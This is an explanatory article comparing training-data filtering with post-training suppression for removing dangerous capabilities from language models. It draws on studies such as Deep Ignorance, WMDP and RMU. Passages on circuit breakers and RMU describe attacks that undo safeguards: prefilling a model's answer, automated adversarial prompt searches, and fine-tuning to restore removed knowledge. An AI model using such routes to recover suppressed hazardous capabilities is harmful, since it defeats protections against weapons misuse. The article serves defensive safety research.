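# Withholding Training Data or Suppressing Capabilities After Training: Which Keeps a Capability Out of an AI Model?

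## How a model acquires a capability, and where it can be stopped

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. By repeatedly drawing from those probabilities, it can produce an answer, an essay or working code. Some of the models' abilities worry the companies that build them, and the usual example is helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer who wants a model without a particular ability has two main options. The first is to remove the relevant text from the training data, which researchers call data filtering or withholding. The second, post-hoc suppression, is to train on everything and then change the finished model so that it no longer shows the ability. Which works better depends largely on how a model acquires its abilities.

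### Pretraining and post-training

Training begins with pretraining, the longest stage. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers that start out random. Commercial systems have billions of them. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

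The loss measures a model's error, so lower is better. It is the average of −log p over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. Predicting a chemistry textbook well requires some knowledge of chemistry, so a model trained on chemistry textbooks learns some, even though no step in this procedure refers to any particular subject.

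Post-training comes next. It consists largely of fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of text, such as examples of good answers to users' questions or of polite refusals. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) write that models gain capabilities "essentially indiscriminately" in pretraining, and that post-training brings these into a form people can use. They give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Its developers could get basic French out of it, although they had not planned this and had trained it on English documents that contained only stray French phrases. Keeping French out would also have been hard, because documents often mix subjects. In the collection of educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, by their classifier's count.

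"What a model has learned" covers several different things:

- Knowledge is a fact the model can state, for example that insulin lowers blood sugar.
- A capability is a task it can do, such as working out a likely diagnosis from a list of symptoms.
- A tendency is a way it is inclined to behave, such as telling worried users to see a doctor.

The difference between knowledge and capability matters to anyone trying to remove either. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fact is typically localized information, whereas a capability comes from many pieces of knowledge working together, often from different fields. A capability may therefore survive the loss of some pieces or re-form from harmless ones. Tendencies are a third category, which developers already test for separately. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026),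 which covers a model for writing code, reports hacking and biology skills as capabilities and gives the model's undesirable "propensities" their own evaluation.

### Two places to intervene

Rathi and Radford wanted a model that was good at biology but bad at medicine. They could not afford to train models large enough to show any dangerous ability, so they used medicine as a proxy domain, a harmless subject that stands in for a dangerous one. Medicine is the forget domain, the subject the model should be bad at. Biology and everything else make up the retain domain.

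Rathi and Radford had to decide what counted as medical, and they relied mostly on the topics in three medical exams. They included symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and neurology, but not epidemiology, pregnancy, psychiatry or psychology. Another team could reasonably have classified several of these topics differently.

To withhold medical data, the developer runs a classifier over the training text, deletes or blanks out whatever it marks as medical, and pretrains on the rest. To suppress medical capabilities, the developer pretrains on all the text and fine-tunes the model afterwards. The fine-tuning might only teach the model to decline medical questions, which leaves its medical knowledge in place. It might instead be unlearning, which targets the knowledge itself, for instance by scrambling the model's internal activity whenever it reads medical text. An option between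 these two is to intervene during pretraining and confine what the model learns about medicine to one part of the network.

A model that never learned medicine still answers medical questions, but its answers can be fluent but nonsensical. When Rathi and Radford asked one of their filtered models how adults usually get botulism, it listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. A developer who wants the model to refuse such questions has to train it to do so separately.

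### The retrain-from-scratch standard

The usual way to check whether unlearning has worked is to compare the altered model with one that never saw the material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) calls the text to be removed the forget set, and counts unlearning as successful if the altered model behaves like one retrained from scratch on the original training text minus that set. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) gives a stricter definition, in which no observer should be able to tell the two models apart.

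This makes filtering the standard for judging unlearning. The retrained model is the one a developer would get from a filter that made no mistakes, and unlearning can at best match it. But real filters make mistakes, and Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens. A model trained on filtered data can therefore fall short of the standard too, and in principle a good unlearning method could beat an inaccurate filter.

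There are two complications. Much of the early work on unlearning dealt with privacy, where the forget set is a definite list of records, such as one customer's files. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the target is a capability, the forget set is a curated sample that represents a subject, and it need not come from the training text. "The same text without medicine" therefore has no meaning until someone decides what counts as medicine. The second complication is that the retrained model usually does not exist, since a company that had paid for the second training run could simply release that model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* objects to the standard because the retrained model is unknown or impossible to audit. Researchers therefore tend to make the comparison on small models, where they can afford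 to train both versions.

Lee and colleagues tested whether a model that answers as if it never learned a capability has really lost it. They trained a small model (100 million parameters) on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on English and Korean text until the two nearly matched, so that it answered as if it had never learned Korean. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. As a control, they trained a network with random weights to copy the same English-only model, then fine-tuned it on Korean in the same way. It learned about as slowly as the English-only model had. The two copies gave the same answers but had started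 from different weights, so something of the Korean must have remained in the bilingual model's weights. An experiment with arithmetic, in which multiplication and division were the unwanted skills, had the same result. These models are small, and Korean made up half of the training text, a far larger share than any dangerous subject would. Even so, the experiments show that a model can answer like one that never learned a capability and still retain some of it.

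The weights alone cannot prove which data went into a model either. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that training on two datasets with no overlap can produce practically the same weights, and concludes that unlearning can only be defined by the procedure the developer followed. That favours filtering slightly, since the developer can at least point to a procedure that excluded the text, or as much of it as the filter caught. For everything else, researchers test indirectly by trying to bring the capability back and seeing how hard it is.

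### Who might try to get it back

How hard it is to get a withheld or suppressed capability from a model depends on what access a person has to it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 6.9 billion parameters against three kinds of access. Some of the models had been trained on text without material related to biological threats.

- Some users can only prompt. They type questions and read answers, as most people do with a commercial chatbot. They can still try tricks. O'Brien and colleagues put 16 solved examples in front of each question, and in another test added strings of text that a computer search had tuned to draw out correct answers.
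- Some users have a model with search tools, so that it can read what it never learned. To imitate this, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model, write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and then tested its own models on them both with the abstract in view and without it.
- Some people can change the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, and the developer cannot call the copies back. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors.

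People in this last group can undo some safeguards without meaning any harm, just by fine-tuning a model on their own documents, as companies routinely do. A few commercial providers also let customers fine-tune a model whose weights stay private, which gives them more access than prompting but less than full access.

A safeguard can hold against one kind of access and fail against another, so a claim that a model lacks a capability means little unless it specifies the assumed user. In its preparedness report, Meta assumed a malicious user with no expertise in developing language models. It therefore left harmful fine-tuning out of the assessment, though it called such tests valuable and said it intended to explore them. That assumption is generous for weights that anyone can download, including people with the expertise to fine-tune them.

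### How researchers measure success

The easiest test to run is a multiple-choice exam. With four options, guessing scores 25%, so the developer in the running example hopes for about 25% on medicine and an unchanged score on biology. But models can learn exam technique as well as the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on a widely used set of questions about biological threats. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a harder version of 1,076 questions, which never shows the model the options together and bases the score on the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

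Loss on held-out text, which the model did not train on, gives a finer measure and works even for small models that would fail any exam. Rathi and Radford used medical papers for the forget domain and papers in biology, physics, mathematics and philosophy for the retain domain. To convert loss into a compute slowdown, they trained a series of unfiltered models with increasing amounts of computing and plotted medical loss against computing. They then found the point on that curve where an unfiltered model had the same medical loss as the filtered one. If the filtered model took 100 times as much computing as that unfiltered model, the slowdown is 100. Filtering acts directly on loss, so some of the rise in medical loss is expected, which weakens the measure. Rathi and Radford therefore also gave their largest models exams and open questions.

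Researchers commonly measure tamper resistance by how much fine-tuning, in tokens or training steps, it takes to bring the model's medical loss or exam score back to the level of an unfiltered model. In a related check, the relearning test, they fine-tune the model on some facts from the forget domain, or on unrelated text, and see whether it recovers other facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

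The most common test in this literature is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a public test of dangerous knowledge, designed to avoid teaching that knowledge. Academics and technical consultants wrote four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security (4,157 in one version of the paper, fewer in others) at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or forms part of hazardous knowledge, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. To test whether scores on these questions reflect hazardous knowledge itself, the team used 122 biology questions it had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

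WMDP measures only what a model can recall, which is less than an attacker needs. Li and colleagues themselves say that a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model without the knowledge probably cannot help much, while a model with it may still be unable to put the steps together. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, adds that accuracy on written tasks may not predict performance in a laboratory, and that developers can optimize a model against the test without removing the underlying ability. This second problem makes a low score less reassuring after unlearning, because unlearning methods typically aim for a low WMDP score.

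Even so, the benchmark remains standard in unlearning research. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) used it on Zephyr-7B, one of the two models on which Li and colleagues had tested their own unlearning method more than two years earlier. Assessments of new models use a broader set of tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports biology results on four other knowledge tests and on tasks in which the model works as an agent with software tools.

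Virology, the subject of many WMDP questions, has a specialized vocabulary and appears in a small share of documents, so a filter can find and discard most of them without losing too much training data. Human psychology, by contrast, appears in novels, court reports, advice columns and arguments on internet forums, and a filter strict enough to remove it would probably leave very little to train on.

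## The case for withholding training data

The argument for filtering is that prompts cannot draw out knowledge a model never learned, and someone who downloads the weights finds no hidden knowledge to recover. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts, Kyle O'Brien, a co-lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, contrasts this with the usual practice of training a model to refuse, which anyone who has the weights can undo by fine-tuning.

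OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 post about a system that generates images from written descriptions, gives another reason to filter training data. The company could add something new to a finished model by fine-tuning it, but removing something the model had already learned would be much harder. It therefore preferred a filter that removed too much data to one that removed too little.

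Filtering also changes what a developer can claim about a finished model. If the model is unable to do something dangerous, the developer doesn't have to show that nobody will find a way around its refusals, as they would for a model that could do it but refuses. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who regard resistance to many kinds of tampering as strong evidence of such inability, and they suggest that filtering could help developers of closed models argue for inability too.

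None of this helps unless a filter can find the relevant text among hundreds of millions of documents at a tolerable cost and keep most of the rest.

### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million English web documents. The last 50 billion, used in the final stage of pretraining, called annealing, included a higher share of academic papers, encyclopedia articles and worked questions. Running a large model on all of this text would have taken too much compute, so the team built a two-step filter. The first step uses little compute and screens everything, flagging some of the text for a second step that uses more.

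The filter first searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which takes only ordinary processors. O'Brien's team built the list from scientific papers collected for WMDP, of which 24,453 related to biological threats and 66,360 to general biology. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract scientific terms from about 15,000 of the threat-related papers and to check whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. They kept the relevant terms for which threat-related papers accounted for at least 40% of appearances, which left 6,178. The filter passes any document that contains fewer than two of these terms, and about 91.6% of the web documents passed.

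The rest go to a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large that the team fine-tuned to recognise threat-related documents. Scientific papers alone would have made poor training examples, since the same knowledge also appears on the web in lectures, news articles and exam questions. The team therefore had another model rewrite papers in those forms, and added web documents that Llama had labelled. The classifier reads each document in pieces and rejects it if any piece scores above a very low threshold, 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

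The team tested the word list together with the classifier, and also on its own, discarding everything the list flagged. The list alone removed 8.42% of the web documents, or roughly 35 million, and 9.36% of the annealing documents. Most of those web documents probably had little to do with biological threats. The list includes the names of a common tick, an HIV drug and a standard laboratory enzyme. In a test set where a little over a third of the documents were threat-related, the list caught 98% of those, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat-related. Threat-related documents are much rarer on the web, so the share of flagged documents that are false alarms must be higher there. When the team used both steps and raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of the web documents.

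Building the two-step filter and running it on all the text took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, only 0.83% of the roughly 3.14 × 10²² needed to train one model. The percentage should be lower for larger models, because they take more computation to train on the same text, while the computation for filtering depends mainly on the amount of text.

The table shows the results before any attempt to restore the knowledge. The two columns of threat questions are the team's two versions of WMDP's biology test, and random guessing would score 25% on both.

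| Filter on web text | Filter on annealing text | Threat questions, options shown together | Threat questions, answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

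On the version that scores each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did better when shown all four options, and even with the best filter, the model scored 9 points above chance, half the unfiltered model's lead. Some of those 9 points may come from exam technique, because the team could remove only the most obviously guessable questions, and some may come from knowledge that got through the filter. Unfamiliarity with exams does not seem to explain the low scores, because a filtered and an unfiltered model both gained about two points when the team trained them on nearly 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents.

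The general tests cover academic subjects, physical common sense, everyday situations and reading. No filter lowered the average by more than about half a point. The apparent gains come mostly from the reading test. The paper gives two scores for the unfiltered model on that test, almost five points apart, so the gains probably mean little.

At this stage, filtering was not clearly better than circuit breaking, the strongest post-hoc method the team tried. Circuit breaking fine-tunes a model so that text on the forbidden subject scrambles its internal activity. Models treated this way scored lower than filtered models when they could see all the answer options, but higher when the test scored each answer separately. Circuit breaking also held up better when the prompt included solved examples, while filtering held up better on average against strings of text tuned by a computer search. Filtering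 had a large advantage only when the team fine-tuned the models to restore the knowledge.

The team also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the threat-related papers with false content, and mixed the results into the annealing text of a filtered model. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and on several tests the model scored higher. They suspect that even false biology made the model more familiar with the subject, which helped it guess.

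Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of documents for each. On WMDP questions the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, which is correct only if one counts from chance:

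- The unfiltered model's lead over guessing was 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points.
- The filtered model's lead was 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points.
- The filter therefore removed 2.9 of 8.7 points, or one third.

Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, so the true fraction could be from about a quarter to two fifths. By the same calculation, O'Brien's best filter removed half of the lead over chance on multiple-choice questions, although the models and questions differed. Anthropic's unfiltered model already scored close to chance, so the filter had little to remove, and the drop of 2.9 points is weak evidence about how filtering would affect models that know far more.

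Chen and colleagues compared six methods of identifying harmful documents, from matching names on a list to giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written definition of harmful content. One method used a "canary" model that specialized in harmful text, and flagged any document that the canary predicted much better than an ordinary model did. The team had no labelled documents for testing, so they generated some with Claude. They graded each method by its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents it finds with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. A perfect classifier scores 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the written definition scored highest, at 0.96, followed by a small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

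The classifiers ranked differently on real pretraining text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on everything, so the team used it as a second check on the small model's choices. The combined filter slightly raised scores on the weapons questions, while the small model alone lowered them. The team attributes this to the generated test documents not resembling real web pages closely enough. A developer who checks only the classifier, without training a model on the filtered text, could easily miss this kind of failure.

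### Filtering individual tokens

Removing whole documents is a crude way to remove a subject. A history of a museum might mention that its founder died of tuberculosis and describe how doctors treated her. A document filter has to discard the whole history or keep the medical passage. In the web text that Rathi and Radford used, 37% of documents were more than one-tenth medical, but their document classifier marked only 18% as medical. Only about half of the tokens in those marked documents were medical. Document filtering therefore removed much harmless text and still left medical text scattered through the remaining documents.

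Filtering tokens requires a label for each token, and no large set of these labels existed. Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers that is hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates this list into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It learns the features by being trained to reconstruct the original list from them. Because so few are active at once, many features correspond to a recognizable subject, such as health in general or research on one drug.

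The researchers took a published sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B. One commercial model wrote a description of each feature, and another judged whether the description was medical. After dropping unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical features. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were active on it at four standard deviations above average. They required two because some of the features also respond to biochemistry. They then labelled any token next to a medical one if any medical feature was active on it at all, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. This is meant to label all three words in "insert the catheter", not just the last.

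Running a model with nine billion parameters over the whole training text would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used these labels, on 8.2 million tokens, to train a much smaller classifier. It reads in both directions because the words after "virus" may reveal whether the text is about disease or computers. On web text, its F1 score was 0.89, compared with 0.81 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large. Part of the gain came from first training the smaller model on educational web pages and medical papers.

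They then tried two ways of using the labels:

- Loss masking lets the model read medical tokens, but the training program ignores its errors in predicting them. In the museum example, the model can use the word "tuberculosis" to predict what comes next, but gets no practice in producing the word itself.
- Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Masking keeps sentences whole, but the model may still learn some medical knowledge from what it reads. Removal prevents this, though it leaves gaps in the text.

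Researchers compared filtering tokens with filtering whole documents by training models of 521 million parameters on text from which the filters had removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same level of medical loss, the models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology, so they kept more of their ability in the field closest to medicine.

The difference was much larger for models with 1.8 billion parameters. Token removal gave a compute slowdown of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. An unfiltered model could therefore match the token-filtered one on medical papers with about a seven-thousandth of the computing. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, and Rathi and Radford increased the two together, so the matching model would have about 1/84 of the parameters and 1/84 of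 the training text (84 × 84 is about 7,000). This makes the token-filtered model about as good on medical papers as an ordinary model with 22 million parameters. The document-filtered model is about as good as an ordinary model with 330 million.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30. It appears to depend on extending the curve past the measured models, because a match at 22 million parameters would fall below the smallest model in the series, which had 61 million. The figure also does not mean that teaching the model medicine would take 7,000 times as much computing, since anyone who wanted to do that would train it on medical text.

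The filtered models also scored about the same as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. When the token-filtered models answered common health questions in their own words, they were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other science or the humanities.

Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. An ordinary model gets better at predicting medical text as it grows, but a filtered one improves more slowly, so the gap between them widens. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same pattern in models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.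 The larger the model, the more filtering hurt its performance on viral proteins, while performance on other proteins stayed largely intact. However, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored what was lost. The trend may also not continue indefinitely. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, and their largest model was far smaller than commercial ones.

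### Mistakes in the labels

A common objection to filtering is that nobody can label text accurately enough. Rathi and Radford tested this by randomly flipping some of their best classifier's labels between medical and non-medical. Flipping a tenth of the labels raises the classifier's error rate from 11% to about 19%, which is less than ten points because some flips correct mistakes. A small increase in the error rate considerably reduced the slowdown from filtering, and further increases had progressively smaller effects. Real classifiers don't make mistakes at random, however, and one that consistently missed a particular kind of medical writing might do either more or less harm than these results suggest.

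A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold, so that the filter removes anything even slightly suspicious. For example, a stricter setting might cut the medical text that gets through tenfold, from 10% to 1%, while discarding a third of all other text. Rathi and Radford found that, in large enough models, stricter filters did bring results closer to their goal of high loss on medical text and low loss on other text. But the stricter filters also made the models worse in every area, so a developer would have to spend more on training to reach the same general ability.

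Labels can also be less detailed than those from the sparse autoencoder. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its whole sentence or document, the classifiers they trained were only slightly worse. They also trained a stronger classifier on labels from a weaker one, and it became more accurate than the weaker one at the token level but not at the document level. These results matter for dangerous subjects, where a small open model's features may be too few or too vague to supply good labels.

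Another kind of error would remain even with better labels. These classifiers detect text about a subject, but the developer wants to remove text that makes a model more capable, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the two are not the same. Some passages may contribute to a medical skill without mentioning medicine, and no classifier of this kind would mark them.

### What filtering costs

The filter itself is cheap, but if a developer discovers after training that it should have covered another subject, the straightforward remedy is to pretrain again, which is expensive. Filtering only the last part of the text would work less well. Rathi and Radford found that starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. Even at the modest scale of O'Brien and colleagues, one training run took about five days on 128 high-end processors, and the contract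 for all of the project's pretraining runs came to $476,000. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the approach powerful but describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

Adding withheld knowledge to a model is easier than removing knowledge it has already learned. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could release a filtered model to the public and train a second version on the missing material for vetted users, without training from scratch. This would be useful for subjects such as virology, where the same knowledge serves vaccine researchers and people who want to cause harm. It would not help open-weight developers much, because they cannot control who uses what they release.

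Filters are most likely to mistakenly remove harmless text when it is close to the boundary with harmful text. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict weapons filter caused the most loss in ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, they saw no significant loss on any of their tests of harmless capabilities. However, O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text may change a model in ways that their own benchmarks would not show.

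OpenAI saw a similar effect with DALL·E 2 when it tried to filter violent and sexual images out of the training data. It set the filters to catch nearly all such images, and they removed about 5% of the dataset, though most of the discarded images broke no rule. To check the filters, OpenAI trained an earlier image model once on filtered data and once on unfiltered data. When asked for pictures of "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered one produced almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%, which helps explain the difference. OpenAI thought that the original images might show women in sexualized contexts more often, and that the filters themselves might also be biased.

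OpenAI corrected this by giving more weight to the kinds of images that the filters had thinned out. If a filter removes three quarters of the dog pictures and half of the cat pictures from a balanced collection, counting each remaining dog picture twice restores the balance. OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate these weights, and the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%. OpenAI could make this correction because someone had noticed the problem, but a developer would have to think to look for a similar distortion in filtered text, such as the loss of much of what a model would read about people with HIV.

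*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds two more difficulties, the many languages of the internet and the cultural biases of content moderation. The experiments on language models described here do little to address the language problem. O'Brien's team, for instance, used an English-language collection, and a list of mostly English terms would miss the same facts in Russian or Chinese.

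### What developers disclose

Filtering is already common in the industry. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research organization GovAI, lists it among five current safeguard practices for preventing such misuse. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues name Anthropic as another company that has mentioned filtering.

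Companies usually say little more than that they filter their training data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result. Anthropic has since published its experiment, with scores for models trained with and without the filter, but this was a research project, not an account of how a particular product was trained. Developers of open-weight models have even more reason to explain what they did, since they cannot add safeguards after release, yet O'Brien said he had seen little from them about this.

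This matters more when developers use filtering to argue for releasing a model. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify making their weights public. But "we filtered the data" can mean very different things. O'Brien's team built versions of its filter that removed 0.94% and 8.42% of the same web text, and one of Anthropic's filters slightly raised the score it was supposed to lower. An outsider cannot tell a strong filter from one that did almost nothing without knowing how much data the developer removed, or how the model compares with an unfiltered one.

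## The case for suppressing a capability after training

A developer can suppress a capability in minutes. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) timed a widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), at about a minute and a half of training on a model with seven billion parameters. Pretraining a model of almost the same size took O'Brien and colleagues several days. This speed matters most when someone discovers a danger after training. A company that finds its finished model is too good at some kind of computer attack can suppress that skill the same day, whereas a new data filter would have no effect until the next pretraining run.

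Suppression also requires much less sorting of documents than filtering does. A filter has to classify every document, and the model learns from whatever the filter misses. Li and colleagues, who introduced RMU along with the WMDP questions, tried to remove a whole subject using only a sample of texts about it. This approach relies on pretraining having already organised the subject inside the model. If a model processes virology papers and virology lectures in similar ways, a change that disrupts its processing of the papers should also disrupt its processing of the lectures, without anyone having to find every lecture.

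Most people who deploy models didn't pretrain them, so they can't filter the pretraining data. A hospital that builds a chatbot on a downloaded model can still suppress what it doesn't want the chatbot to discuss.

The usual objection is that fine-tuning can restore suppressed knowledge. This is a serious problem for open-weight models, but Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for companies that keep their weights private. If such a company lets customers fine-tune its model, a malicious customer could teach dangerous material to a filtered model as well. The company can run the unlearning procedure after the customer's fine-tuning, just before deploying the model. This seems practical, since the procedure takes a minute and a half per model.

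Finally, a developer that suppresses a capability after training still has the full model. It can let vetted users use that model, as Li and colleagues propose, provided that it verifies who they are and keeps the model from being stolen. A developer that filters its training data has to train a second version for those users.

How well suppression works depends on the method. Some methods change only what the model will say, while others interfere with how it processes the subject.

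### Refusal training

A developer can teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with polite refusals. Another method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred of two answers to the same request more probable relative to the other. Neither method is designed to remove knowledge from the model.

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) measured how easily people could get around this training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model trained to refuse, complied with 12% of a standard set of harmful requests when asked plainly, and with 85% when the attacker also supplied the opening words of the answer. They argue that refusal training gives the model a refusing state but the model can still reach harmful ones, so an attacker only has to get it past the first few words of its answer.

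Refusal training is still useful and can work better than those figures suggest. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) used DPO with 40,000 pairs of answers on four small models while also training them on medicine. Jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) then succeeded 2.5% to 29% of the time, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Innocent users can also tell what has happened when a model refuses, which they often can't with the deeper methods.

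### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Gradient ascent adjusts them to raise the loss on the forget set, so each step makes the model worse at predicting that text. The developer minimizes the average of log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to a forget text x. As p(x) approaches zero, log p(x) falls without limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point.

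It therefore tends to wreck the whole model. When Ling and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B, the model's score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 63.7% to 27.3%, close to what guessing would score. But its score on MMLU, a four-choice exam covering 57 subjects, also fell, from 58.1% to 27.0%. When asked which pigment makes plants green, the model produced a string of punctuation marks.

The common remedy is to add a second loss that penalizes changes on retain text. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) describes a method called LLMU, which penalizes differences between the altered model's predictions on ordinary text and the original model's. Li and colleagues had little success with LLMU on Zephyr-7B. The biology score fell only to 59.5%, while MMLU fell to 44.7% and the model could hardly hold a conversation.

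Negative preference optimization (NPO) tries to fix the missing stopping point instead. It treats each forget text as the rejected answer in a preference pair. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give its loss as the average of

−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(p(x)/p₀(x))).

Here p₀(x) is the original model's probability for the text, β is a setting, and σ is a function that turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. Once p(x) is far below p₀(x), this loss is close to zero and nearly flat, so further training changes the model very little.

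### Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

RMU works on the model's internal activity instead of its output. A model processes each token in a series of layers, and the numbers that represent the token at a given layer are its activations. One can treat them as a vector, with a length and a direction. RMU changes the weights so that the activations at one chosen layer go wrong on forget text and stay as they were on everything else. Its loss has two parts:

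L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t of the retain set

The symbols mean the following:

- h(t) is the vector of activations for token t at the chosen layer, in the model that the developer is changing.
- h₀(t) is the same vector in a frozen copy of the original model.
- u is a vector of length 1 in a random direction, drawn once and then fixed.
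- c is a number that sets how long the target vector should be.
- α sets how much the retain loss counts against the forget loss.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two vectors.

The forget loss pulls the activations for every token of forget text towards the same meaningless point, c·u. Li and colleagues found that later layers have difficulty processing very large activations from an early layer, which is why the size of c matters. The retain loss penalizes changes to the activations on ordinary text. The procedure updates weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory and time.

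Li and colleagues tested RMU on three open-weight models. Biology scores fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on Zephyr-7B, from 75.3% to 30.7% on Yi-34B and from 74.8% to 34.0% on Mixtral-8x7B. No model lost more than two points on MMLU. For one biology question and one computer security question, the team also ran an automated search for a string of text that would get Yi-34B to answer. The search took fewer than 50 steps on the original model. On the unlearned model, it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. Two questions are a very small test, and other researchers have since recovered much of what RMU hides.

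RMU produces this gibberish because it floods the model's internal activity with junk whenever the context looks hazardous, according to *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the Alignment Forum. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) reports that RMU is highly sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, it distorts the activations for all later tokens, including those of any harmless question that follows.

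RMU also removed more than Li and colleagues wanted. Scores on college biology and college computer science held up, but scores on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply. This was partly because of the retain set, the texts used to preserve the model's other knowledge. The team had collected harmless biology and security texts for it, but found that RMU worked better with unrelated Wikipedia articles, because similar texts risked teaching the model what it was supposed to forget. As a result, nothing in the training showed the model which parts of virology to keep. The team did not apply RMU to chemistry because it was unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

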